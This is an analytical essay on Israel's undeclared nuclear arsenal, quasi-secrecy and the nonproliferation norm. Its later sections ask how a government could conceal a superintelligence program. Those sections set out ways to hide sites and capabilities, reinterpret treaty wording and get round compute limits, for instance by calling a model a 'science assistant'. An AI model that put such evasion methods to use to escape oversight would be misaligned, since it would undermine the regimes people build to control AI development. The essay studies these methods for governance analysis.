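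Those figures assume that a leak does as much harm as a failed exposure, but it could easily do more. The bystanders would learn about both the violation and E's cover-up. If that raised each bystander's chance of breaking the rule to 35 percent, the 79 percent threshold would fall to about 52 percent.

But a leak could also do less harm if governments can treat it as unconfirmed. If each bystander had a 10 percent chance of breaking the rule after an unacknowledged leak, silence would lead to 1.5 expected violators even if a leak was certain. Silence does better than an exposure with a 10 percent chance of success as long as each bystander's chance of breaking the rule stays below about 21 percent. A policy like Israel's, which has survived repeated leaks, makes sense as a way to protect the norm only if people react much less to what they know unofficially than to what a government has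 confirmed.

The same 21 percent threshold limits how often E can hide violations. If E hides them so often that bystanders grow suspicious, and each becomes more than 21 percent likely to break the rule when E says nothing, E would do better to expose A, even with little hope of stopping A.

The example assumes that all violators are equally bad and that bystanders decide independently of each other. In a real arms race, one bystander building a bomb would make others more likely to build one, so a failed exposure or a leak could be much worse than in the table.

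### How a forbidden practice became normal

Carnegie and Carson worry about leaks because a leak takes away the enforcer's control over what others know. In *Killing Norms Softly*, Banka and Quinn (2018) studied a case in which leaks helped a government get away with a practice it had previously treated as forbidden.

Their subject is American targeted killing, which they define as the deliberate killing of a named person, approved by officials without independent judicial process. President Ford banned assassination by executive order in 1976, after a Senate committee investigated CIA plots against foreign leaders. For the next 25 years, presidents treated the ban as a tight limit on killing specific people abroad, including suspected terrorists. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration secretly reinterpreted the ban. President Obama, who left office in 2017, authorized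 563 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen, according to a count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Some targeted people whose names the Americans did not know.

Newspapers reported on the killings almost from the start, but the program remained officially secret for years. Obama's first press secretary later said that he had been told not to acknowledge that it existed. Meanwhile, officials anonymously told reporters how precise and effective it was. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA, said in 2009 that he could not discuss covert operations but that they had been "very effective". John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, finally admitted in April 2012 that the government carried out such strikes. The government released casualty figures in July 2016, which drew little reaction.

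Banka and Quinn call this mixture of official secrecy, leaks and selective disclosure "quasi-secrecy". They describe it in four stages:

1. The government secretly permits something that it used to forbid.
2. Credible reports appear, and the government will neither confirm nor deny them.
3. Officials leak flattering information while the program remains officially secret.
4. If there has been no serious backlash, the government admits to the practice and defends it, but still withholds much of the detail.

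Secrecy helped the government because its critics had no agreed facts to argue from and no official who would answer them. The leaks got the public used to the killings. By the time the government was willing to argue its case, the practice seemed old, and people could reasonably but wrongly assume that someone had already debated and settled whether it was acceptable. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 83 percent of Americans supported Obama's policy. Congress and the courts did little to obstruct it.

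Banka and Quinn think quasi-secrecy grew out of competing pressures, such as foreign governments' wish to hide their cooperation and the administration's wish to take credit. They don't claim that anyone planned it from the beginning or that it always works.

Lester and Lacquement (2019), two scholars at the US Army War College, doubt that Banka and Quinn's argument explains the change at all. In *Article Review 117*, they point out that Banka and Quinn rely on a single case. The ban was fairly new and perhaps never firmly established, and Ford's order did not define assassination. They also think drones and the 2001 law in which Congress authorized military force may explain the change better. Killing enemies in war had never been taboo the way peacetime assassination was, and drones made it easier to do without risking American soldiers.

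This objection is serious because a frightened public might have accepted the killings even if President Bush had openly asked for permission. Banka and Quinn suggest comparing the case with American torture and detention without trial, which also involved secrecy but were harder to legitimise. If all of these practices involved secrecy and leaks, something else must explain why people received them differently. The safest conclusion is that quasi-secrecy can help a government normalise what the public is already inclined to tolerate.

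### When half-known violations preserve a norm

Even on that cautious reading, partial secrecy did not protect the American ban on targeted killing. The most obvious difference from the nuclear cases is who kept the secret. The United States hid Israel's weapons partly because it wanted other countries to keep obeying the nonproliferation norm. With targeted killing, the executive both violated the ban and interpreted it. It used secrecy to give itself more freedom to act, and no separate enforcer had an interest in keeping the ban intact.

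The effect on the norm also depends on what the violator says when the secret starts to come out. Obama's officials leaked information to show that the killings were precise, effective and legal, so each leak was partly an argument that the old limit no longer made sense. Israel has offered no such defence of its arsenal. It imprisoned Vanunu and still repeats a pledge that would be pointless if openly having the bomb were acceptable, which at least concedes that it has something to hide.

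In Banka and Quinn's terms, Israel has spent half a century at the second stage, refusing to confirm what newspapers widely report. The "selective nuclear disclosure" that some Israeli strategists now recommend would take it to the third, with officials publicizing the weapons while the government still declined to answer questions about them. If Banka and Quinn are right about the mechanism, this disclosure would do more to make an undeclared arsenal seem normal than hostile leaks would.

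Repetition probably matters too. The strikes were in the news repeatedly for more than a decade, whereas a hidden arsenal gives the public little to get used to. Israel has helped keep its arsenal out of sight by not testing weapons, or at least not in a way that anyone could prove.

Official silence also does more to limit pessimism about a norm than to reduce fear of the violator. A neighbour's generals plan around intelligence reports, and an American refusal to comment will not reassure them once they are convinced that the bomb exists. Governments further away care mainly about what other countries will tolerate, so silence can still influence them because nobody has publicly accepted the violation. Once the facts are widely known, silence can usually do no more than protect the norm's standing among countries that the violator does not directly threaten.

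The norm may instead survive in a narrower form. A government that watches the United States tolerate a discreet violation may conclude that the real rule is against being caught in public. American policy gave some grounds for that conclusion. The United States asked Israel not to test or announce its weapons, quietly pressed South Africa not to demonstrate its program, and tried to dissuade Pakistan from a test that would reveal what it had, but all three countries still built bombs.

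## Did the Israeli exception weaken the norm against nuclear weapons?

American officials hoped in 1969 that other countries would still join the NPT as long as nobody acknowledged Israel's bomb. If the silence worked, we would expect Israel's neighbours to have joined the treaty, stayed in it and felt less pressure to arm. We would expect governments to have cited Israel when they refused new obligations or broke old ones if the exception weakened the norm.

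Both predictions can come true, because a government can stay in the treaty while complaining about Israel for decades, as Egypt has done. It also matters whether a complaint is about Israel's weapons or its silence about them. Israel's neighbours would have feared a declared arsenal too, so opacity can be blamed or credited only for what the silence added or prevented.

The membership figures are consistent with what the officials hoped. Australia ratified the treaty in 1973, Japan in 1976 and Egypt in 1981. Saudi Arabia joined in 1988, two years after Vanunu's photographs appeared, and when Oman joined in 1997, Israel became the only Middle Eastern state outside the treaty. The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The Times of Israel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure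 human control of weapons* lists only nine countries that have nuclear weapons or are believed to have them.

But not every state that joined has complied. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran were all members when they hid nuclear work that inspectors or Western intelligence agencies later linked to weapons.

### Egypt stays in and refuses more

Days after news of Dimona broke in December 1960, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, warned that Egypt would get atomic weapons too if Israel built them. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and China for help during the 1960s, and both refused. It signed the NPT in 1968 but put off ratifying it for thirteen years, giving Israel's absence from the treaty as the reason. When Egypt ratified in 1981, Israel had conceded nothing on Dimona, but the two countries had made peace and Egypt wanted to buy power reactors from Western suppliers, who expected their customers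 to be members of the treaty.

Egypt has been much less willing to accept further arms control agreements. It never signed the 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons, and it has not ratified the bans on biological weapons and nuclear tests. It has also rejected the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access than the NPT's basic safeguards do. Egyptian diplomats have said repeatedly that they will not take on more obligations while Israel stays outside the NPT.

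This is the best evidence that the exception did harm, and the harm reached beyond nuclear weapons. Egypt still did not build a bomb. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare some past experiments, but the agency found no weapons program.

Cirincione, in *Time to Stop Pretending Israel Does Not Have Nuclear Weapons*, writes that American silence at first seemed to help, "perhaps relieving public pressure on neighboring Arab states" to copy Israel. He now wants the silence to end, so he has no obvious motive to overstate its benefits. But he is right to say "perhaps," because Egypt's leaders have raised the Israeli arsenal at one treaty conference after another rather than using the silence as an excuse to ignore it. If the silence helped them, it did so by letting them treat the arsenal as a diplomatic grievance, whereas an Israeli announcement might have forced them to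 treat it as a military emergency.

### Iraq wanted a bomb to cancel out Israel's

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and began seeking nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In recordings of his meetings from the late 1970s, captured by American forces during the 2003 invasion, Saddam Hussein told colleagues that an Arab bomb would neutralise Israel's and allow the Arabs to fight a long conventional war. In June 1981, after Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad, he argued publicly that any country that wanted peace should help the Arabs get a bomb to match the ones Israel already had.

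Israel's official silence about its nuclear weapons did not discourage Saddam from seeking his own. He had other reasons to want the bomb, including a rivalry with Iran that became a war in 1980 and an ambition to lead the Arab world. But no other leader in the region tied his program so directly to Israel's weapons.

The UN Security Council, with American support, condemned the Osirak raid and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, which Israel never did. After the raid, Iraq greatly expanded its nuclear effort and moved it into secret uranium enrichment. Some historians therefore think the raid turned a hesitant program into a determined one, though others reply that Iraq would have had plutonium sooner if the reactor had survived.

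### Iran complains about being attacked

Iran, then ruled by the Shah, ratified the NPT in 1970. Four years later it proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East at the United Nations, with Egypt's backing. Its later interest in nuclear weapons had much to do with Iraq, which used chemical weapons against Iranian troops in the 1980s. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had run a nuclear weapons program and halted it in 2003, the year the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein. Israel's arsenal had changed little in that time, so it cannot by itself explain why Iran's effort grew and then stopped.

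American experts have nevertheless included Israel among Iran's motives. The 2026 congressional letter, which Cirincione reprints, quotes 2015 testimony by Anthony Cordesman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who said that Iranians look around and see "a very well developed Israeli nuclear missile force". That summer Iran accepted strict limits on its program in a deal with six powers, although Israel gave up nothing. The United States left the deal in 2018.

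Since the attacks of June 2025 and February 2026, Iranian politicians have argued openly about leaving the NPT. In June 2025, 221 of the 223 members of parliament present voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, according to Iran's Mehr News Agency, and members have since registered at least ten bills to leave the treaty. One member told parliament that crowds used to call nuclear energy Iran's right and now say the same of a nuclear warhead.

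In March 2026, Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the NPT. According to the Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, a spokesman for parliament's national security committee justified the bill by complaining that the treaty had "neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor prevented repeated strikes on nuclear sites. He also said that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons had not changed. In October the Paydari Front, a hardline faction, went further. It objected to a treaty that divides countries into haves and have-nots and argued that recent wars prove Iran needs nuclear weapons for deterrence, according to *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026). Khatiri writes for the Middle East Forum, a hawkish American think tank, but the statements he quotes were public.

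On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, asked the authorities to study withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire en Iran*, 2026). Eleven days later the chairman of the national security committee said parliament could urgently pass an exit law if the leadership decided to leave. The foreign ministry's spokesman replied that the treaty binds Iran as long as Iran belongs to it. NEWSru.co.il reported both statements.

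These politicians are angry mainly because two nuclear-armed states bombed a treaty member and the treaty did not help it. Their anger has little to do with American refusals to comment on Israel's weapons. The two-class objection applies to Israel, but at least as well to the five lawful nuclear powers. If Iran leaves the treaty, Israel's conduct will have contributed a great deal to that decision, far more than its opacity.

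The norm, which depends on fear of disapproval, also still has some influence on the debate. Khatiri quotes a member of the national security committee who opposes leaving because other countries could see it as a move towards weapons and act together against Iran.

### Saudi Arabia looks across the Gulf

Saudi leaders cite Iran as the reason they might seek a nuclear weapon. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that the kingdom would seek one if Iran developed one, and in 2023 he repeated that "we will have to get one". He has made no such threat about Israel, which has had nuclear weapons for his whole life.

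A nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 has made his words more pressing. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains that the agreement could lead to uranium enrichment on Saudi soil, at first below 5 percent and perhaps later to 20 percent. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Saudi Arabia also refused to accept the Additional Protocol, and American intelligence agencies have told Congress that it has not ruled out a weapons program, according to Ynet's *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*. The agreement is due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress vote to stop it.

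President Trump says he will not complete the civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia unless the kingdom establishes normal relations with Israel, although the signed text contains no such condition (The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*). Saudi Arabia's stated objection to normal relations concerns a Palestinian state and does not mention Dimona. Israel may still affect Saudi planning in other ways. The kingdom signed a mutual defence agreement with nuclear-armed Pakistan in September 2025, about a week after Israel bombed Hamas officials in Qatar, another American partner in the Gulf.

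The neighbouring United Arab Emirates offers even stronger evidence that the Israeli exception did not undermine restraint everywhere. In 2009 it gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its own agreement with Washington, while Israel did both without inspection. But the Emirates also secured a promise of terms as good as any other country in the region might get. The Saudi agreement could therefore lead to the reopening of the Emirati one, because of an exception made for Saudi Arabia rather than for Israel.

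### The zone that never met

Israel's position caused the most diplomatic difficulty in 1995, when NPT members had to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its initial 25 years. The United States wanted to make it permanent. Arab governments, led by Egypt, did not want to give up their leverage while Israel remained outside the treaty. They let the permanent extension pass without a vote in return for a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the resolution, which did not name Israel.

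The extension took effect at once, but negotiations on the zone that include Israel have not begun. In 2010 the treaty's members agreed that all the states of the region should attend a conference on the zone in 2012. The United States called it off that November, saying the countries concerned had not agreed on the conditions for it. Egypt walked out of a treaty meeting in protest the following spring.

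At the 2015 review, Arab states wanted the UN Secretary-General to convene the conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction by a fixed date, even if its agenda was still in dispute. The United States, Britain and Canada refused. Because review conferences decide by consensus, their refusal also meant that four weeks of work on the rest of the treaty produced no agreed document. Israel attended only as an observer and could not block consensus itself, but the American objection protected it just as well.

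Israel says that a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East can only come after peace and mutual recognition, because several of its enemies have violated the NPT while belonging to it. The cases of Iraq, Syria and Libya give this argument some force. Arab diplomats reply that their governments have already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, which Israel refuses to do.

Opacity makes Israel's arsenal harder to negotiate away than a declared one would be. South Africa dismantled six bombs, told the world about them in 1993, and let inspectors check its records against its remaining uranium. Israel could not trade away its weapons under similar inspection without first admitting to them. American officials cannot easily propose such a trade either, because they would have to say what Israel was giving up.

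Arab governments then took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which decided in 2018 that the Secretary-General should convene a conference by 2019. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) includes the text. The conference now meets every November. Its sixth session, in 2025, drew 22 members and four observers (China, France, Russia and Britain), according to the official United Nations report (2026). Israel and the United States do not attend. At the seventh session last month, Russia's envoy said the American absence was regrettable but made no practical difference, whereas the conference could not achieve its aims without Israel, Iran's Javan Online reported. That argument suits the Russian and Iranian governments politically, but it is hard to dispute.

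### What sank the 2026 review

The zone was on the agenda again when the treaty's members met in New York in April and May 2026, but a dispute over Iran kept them from reaching agreement. The final draft said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on that sentence. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the text forward because there was no consensus, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). In his closing remarks, Iran's representative described the attackers as two possessors of nuclear weapons, treating Israel's arsenal as a fact.

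It was the third review in a row to end without an agreed text, and Viet called the result disastrous. Kimball argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but have been weak in following through.

The three failures were not all due to Israel. The dispute over the zone caused the 2015 failure. In 2022, Russia blocked agreement because of a dispute over its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. In 2026, Israel was involved as an attacker, and its undeclared weapons were at most a minor factor. None of the failures changed any country's legal duties under the treaty.

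### Did open defiance do more damage?

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 May. Pakistan had been able to build a bomb for about a decade, so India's public violation of the norm led it to reveal a capability it already had. Pakistan had started its program in 1972, after losing a war with India, and sped it up after India's 1974 nuclear explosion.

No member of the NPT followed the two countries. Brazil joined the treaty four months after the tests, and Libya gave up its weapons program in 2003. But the penalties did not last, and besides the American waivers, India received what looked like a reward. Congress passed the Hyde Act in 2006 to allow nuclear trade with India, and in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted it from their rule against nuclear sales to states that refuse full inspection. India has kept its bombs and now has much of the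 civil benefit of NPT membership.

North Korea's defiance was more extreme. It joined the NPT in 1985, cheated, and in 2003 announced its withdrawal, and it is still the only country to have left. It tested its first bomb in 2006 and has tested five more since. The Security Council imposed heavy sanctions, and neither South Korea nor Japan built a bomb in response. Yet polls now regularly find that about seven in ten South Koreans want one. When the treaty's members met in New York in 2026, negotiators dropped any mention of North Korea from the final draft, apparently because Russia objected.

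Pakistan in the 1980s is the closest parallel to Israel, because American presidents kept certifying that it had no nuclear device. The certifications did not reassure India, whose government had its own intelligence and, by most accounts, ordered usable weapons towards the end of the decade. Meanwhile, a network run by A. Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment program, began selling centrifuge technology abroad. Iran was a customer by 1987, and Libya and North Korea came later. Nobody can show that an honest certification would have stopped Khan, but the United States did shield Pakistan, which supplied all three countries, from sanctions on its nuclear program.

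| Case | How officials treated it | What rivals did | Wider effect on the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel since the late 1960s | The US stayed silent and kept selling arms | Iraq sought a bomb, partly to match Israel's | Egypt refused further treaties, and the zone dispute sank the 2015 review |
| Pakistan in the 1980s | US presidents certified that it had no device | India built usable weapons | Khan's network sold enrichment technology to Iran |
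| India and Pakistan from 1998 | Condemnation, with US penalties soon waived | Pakistan answered India's tests with its own | India later gained nuclear trade without joining the NPT |
| North Korea from 2006 | UN sanctions | South Korea and Japan have not built a bomb | Most South Koreans now say they want one |

Judged only by how rivals reacted, undeclared weapons did at least as much harm as open defiance, and arguably more. Iraq and India both reacted to weapons that no government had acknowledged, and the threat mechanism would explain both reactions. Open defiance also did harm by changing what governments thought they could get away with. India showed that a country could test, wait and be forgiven, and American law and supplier rules now contain an exemption for India but nothing comparable for Israel.

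### Other reasons for restraint

The comparison is rough because these countries differed in much more than how openly they held their weapons. South Korea and Japan have American troops on their soil and a promise of nuclear protection, while Iraq had neither. Egypt has received large amounts of American military aid since its peace with Israel, and Saudi Arabia has long relied on American forces. All of these governments except Iraq would have risked American support by building a bomb, even if Israel's had been public.

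Some states could not have built a nuclear weapon soon anyway, as the 1969 American study noted of the Arab states. When Libya gave up its program, much of the equipment it had bought from Khan was still in crates.

Israel also used force, destroying Iraq's reactor in 1981 and one that Syria was building in 2007, then attacking Iran's program in 2025 and 2026. The Middle East may have only one nuclear state today because of these attacks rather than the strength of the norm. The attacks have also given Iranians their strongest argument for leaving the NPT, so force may have kept the number of bombs down while weakening the treaty.

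Leaks offer a slightly better test, because they change what the public knows without changing the arsenal. No Arab member left the NPT after Vanunu's revelations in 1986 or Olmert's slip in 2006, and several more Arab states joined in the decade after Vanunu. This may be because leaks are harmless as long as nobody confirms them, or because Arab governments had already taken Israel's bomb into account and confirmation would have changed nothing. Only an official announcement could show which explanation is right, and Israel has never made one.

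The argument that opacity preserved the norm is plausible for the treaty's first decade or so, when membership was still unsettled, Egypt had not ratified, and governments such as West Germany and Japan were weighing whether to give up the option of building nuclear weapons. It is much weaker after the early 1980s, because the countries most worried about Israel had by then made up their minds without waiting for it to acknowledge its arsenal. The argument that the exception weakened the norm is better documented but narrower. It rests on Egypt's refusals, Saddam Hussein's own words and thirty years of dispute over a proposed weapons-free zone in the Middle East. Most of that damage came from the weapons themselves, but opacity made it harder to repair because states cannot negotiate limits on an arsenal that its owner will not admit to having.

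## Which parts of a superintelligence program could a government leave undeclared?

Several secrets about Israel's nuclear program came out at different times. American officials learned in 1960 that the construction site in the Negev was a reactor. They soon suspected it was for weapons, and by 1974 their intelligence agencies had concluded that Israel had made some. But Israel has never called itself a nuclear power or accepted that owning a bomb counts as "introducing" one.

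A government that wanted superintelligence could withhold the same four things, together or separately.

| What the government withholds | What Israel did | What an AI program could do |
|---|---|---|
| The site | Passed Dimona off as a textile plant, and never showed visitors the reprocessing plant | Build a datacentre inside a military base and leave it off every public register |
| The purpose of a known site | Called the reactor "exclusively for peaceful purposes" | Say that a national computing centre does climate and medical research, while it mostly trains general-purpose AI |
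| The capability reached | Never said whether it had assembled a bomb, or how many | Admit that a model exists, but keep its test results secret and use it only internally |
| The label | Denied that possession was "introduction" | Describe the system accurately, but call it a research tool |

The site is probably the hardest of these to hide. A commission that advises Congress on China has proposed an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues picture a compound in the desert and point out that satellites would easily observe it.

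The purpose of a datacentre is easier to hide than the purpose of Dimona was. Anyone who found the reprocessing plant there could guess what it was for. A datacentre's owner can switch the same chips from answering customers' questions to training a more powerful model within a day, without any new construction.

Capability is even harder for outsiders to judge if the owner never releases the model. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks. According to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay that campaigns for a ban, the head of the National Security Agency said Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The public knows this because the company and the agency's head chose to disclose it. A government laboratory with the same model could have used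 it without disclosing it.

Israel protected its label by defining a word so narrowly that its arsenal fell outside it. The United States has done the opposite with "super intelligence". President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country would use the term for all artificial intelligence, and that he hoped other nations would do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*. He probably did not intend to hide anything. But if a rival accused the United States of building super intelligence, an American official could now agree without disclosing an advanced program, because the term would also cover a tax agency's chatbot.

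The label is also the easiest of the four to keep withholding, because a leak can't settle what the word means, even if a photograph proves that a building exists or a defector describes the work inside.

### Nothing like a nuclear test

Rabin and Warnke never settled what "introducing" nuclear weapons meant, but they agreed that a test would count as introducing them. A nuclear test happens at a particular time and place, and other countries can usually detect it without the owner's help. When the Vela satellite recorded a double flash in 1979, experts disagreed about whether it was a nuclear explosion, but nobody disputed that a nuclear explosion would count. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful but could not deny that it had happened.

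Governments might agree on every fact about an AI system, including how its owner trained it and how it scored on every test, and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

The closest thing to a nuclear test would be the start of an "intelligence recursion", which is Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI research that AI systems carry out with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. But a laboratory would probably hand over the work task by task, and nobody outside would notice when the last human stopped contributing.

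A government that wants to stay ambiguous about superintelligence can still test its models. Israel gave up a full nuclear test in its bargain with Nixon, so it had to trust designs it had not openly proved. An AI laboratory tests its models constantly and indoors, so it can know how good they are without disclosing anything. It also never has to decide to cross a line, because each model is only somewhat better than the last, which nobody called superintelligence. Officials who deny having built superintelligence may therefore sincerely believe it.

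However, the lack of a clear line makes it harder for a government to reassure its rivals. Israel's defenders could point out that nobody had proved an Israeli test. A country whose laboratory had stopped well short of superintelligence could not cite the absence of a comparable event, and a nervous rival might assume the laboratory had gone further.

A norm is harder to enforce when people don't agree on what would violate it. American lawmakers could penalise a country for setting off a nuclear device because they knew what that meant. In their theory of when enforcers reveal violations, Carnegie and Carson also assume that a bystander will recognise a violation from the evidence. With superintelligence, a bystander could accept all the evidence and still say that nobody had broken the rule.

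### Drawing a line with numbers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that believes superintelligence could kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector can test for that, so its rules draw the line by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

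| Training | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition's technical body makes an exception |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

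Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in two years. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility. The upper threshold is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed that threshold. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

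Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also note that numerical caps prevent disputes over wording. As a precedent, they cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Like a nuclear test, a training run over the limit would be an event with a date and a size, but it would not produce seismic waves that other countries could detect.

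Under Article II of the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Israel never faced such a rule. If the Americans could have presumed that any country separating plutonium without inspection was making a bomb, Ben-Gurion's talk of peaceful purposes would have been irrelevant.

Numerical limits on compute would not be enough for long, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as good as one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. They therefore also restrict research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), such as better methods for training general-purpose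 models and more efficient AI chips. Unlike a numerical limit, that wording is open to dispute.

### Wordings without a number

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets no threshold for what counts as developing superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, which asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met. The statement is a public appeal meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, so it doesn't need a treaty's definitions, but an enforceable ban would. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reads it as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence.

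Lawmakers have since had to choose their own wording. A bill introduced by the British MP Alex Sobel in September 2026 defines superintelligence by its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, in a way that could seriously damage national security. The bill would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources someone could use to build such a system (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban the same month. Their bill would create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

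*Superintelligence Strategy* has a different target, a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Hendrycks and colleagues give no number for this either. They list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which have no fixed solution. In their scheme, a project's owner can expect sabotage if a rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk.

### The science assistant

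Suppose a state laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and calls it a science assistant. The model helps with a few published papers on new materials, but the laboratory uses it mostly to design experiments and write code for its successor. The government says the laboratory is building a tool for scientific discovery, which is true but leaves out the work on the successor.

This laboratory's training run is twenty times over the limit in the MIRI draft, so it is a violation whatever the assistant is for. The draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses that the coalition considers safe. But the government would have had to declare the program to get one, and either the United States or China could have vetoed the exception.

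If progress continued at the historical rate, a laboratory that waited three years could train an equally good assistant with about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is under the ban, though the laboratory would still need the inspectors' approval. Or it could use a model trained before the agreement took effect, without further training. The compute limits would no longer stop it, and whether the work was allowed would depend on the research rules.

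Those rules exempt work on specific applications, including "scientific discovery", provided that it does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. Improving a general-purpose successor is clearly outside the exemption if everyone knows what the laboratory is doing. But the government could say that the successor is another science tool, that its improvements are mainly in chemistry, and that any wider improvement is not "material". It would be accepting the rule but reading it so that its own program complied, which is very close to what Israel did with "introduce".

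An earlier version of the text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is stricter. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind leading models, with no exemption for science, so the laboratory's stated purpose would be no defence. Scher and colleagues reasonably wanted to keep the restrictions narrow and preserve useful research, but it is easier to dispute whether a narrower rule applies.

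Under the newer draft, a research division of the coalition would rule on what counts as restricted, whereas in 1968 only the two governments could say what "introduce" meant. However, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions. If the laboratory belonged to one of them, that country could block an unwelcome ruling, and the dispute over the definition would end much as it did when Johnson told Warnke to stop pressing.

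The example is also less hypothetical than it was when MIRI's researchers wrote the draft. They thought checking what an existing model was doing would be much harder than checking whether someone was training a new one. In August 2025 they were not too worried about this, because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. In September 2026, The Indian Express described leading models as contributing to the design of their own successors.

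The 2025 Statement is the easiest to evade. The laboratory can say that it is developing a science assistant and has no superintelligence, and it can say the same about each later model. By the time that claim became absurd, the prohibition would have failed. Thezvi's reading is harder to evade, because a program devoted to improving its successor looks like something that could lead to superintelligence. But the government could still insist that the chance was small, and nobody has an agreed way to calculate it.

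The British bill defines superintelligence by what a system is capable of, so a government could not defend its system by saying that it was obedient. It could still deny that the system had the capability, and nobody would want to test that by experiment. The bill's restrictions on precursors would probably constrain governments more. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the bill, uses a definition that is easier to escape. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems "which no human can control", so any government that believed it was in control could honestly say that it had built something else.

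The laboratory could also deny that it was making a bid for dominance and promise to share its discoveries. If a rival accused it of starting an intelligence recursion, it could have a scientist approve each experiment in person and say that the AI was only assisting. Israel may do something similar if, as Cohen suggests, it leaves some weapons a few hours short of full assembly. But a rival that did not believe the laboratory could attack anyway, however good its answer. It could also attack a real science assistant that alarmed it. The "bid" wording is therefore the hardest to evade with explanations, but it works poorly as a norm because a government cannot know in advance what it has to avoid.

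### When everyone says what they are building

This analysis may seem too subtle for a field in which developers advertise their ambitions. Persuasion quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI is "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. The American Manhattan Project for superintelligence also began as a public recommendation.

Because AI developers have talked openly about superintelligence, a sudden silence would be suspicious. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If one leading AI developer stopped talking about superintelligence while the others carried on, its rivals might draw a similar conclusion. Old statements would also be hard to take back. Ben-Gurion had never announced that he wanted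 a bomb, so he had no such statement to explain when he called Dimona peaceful.

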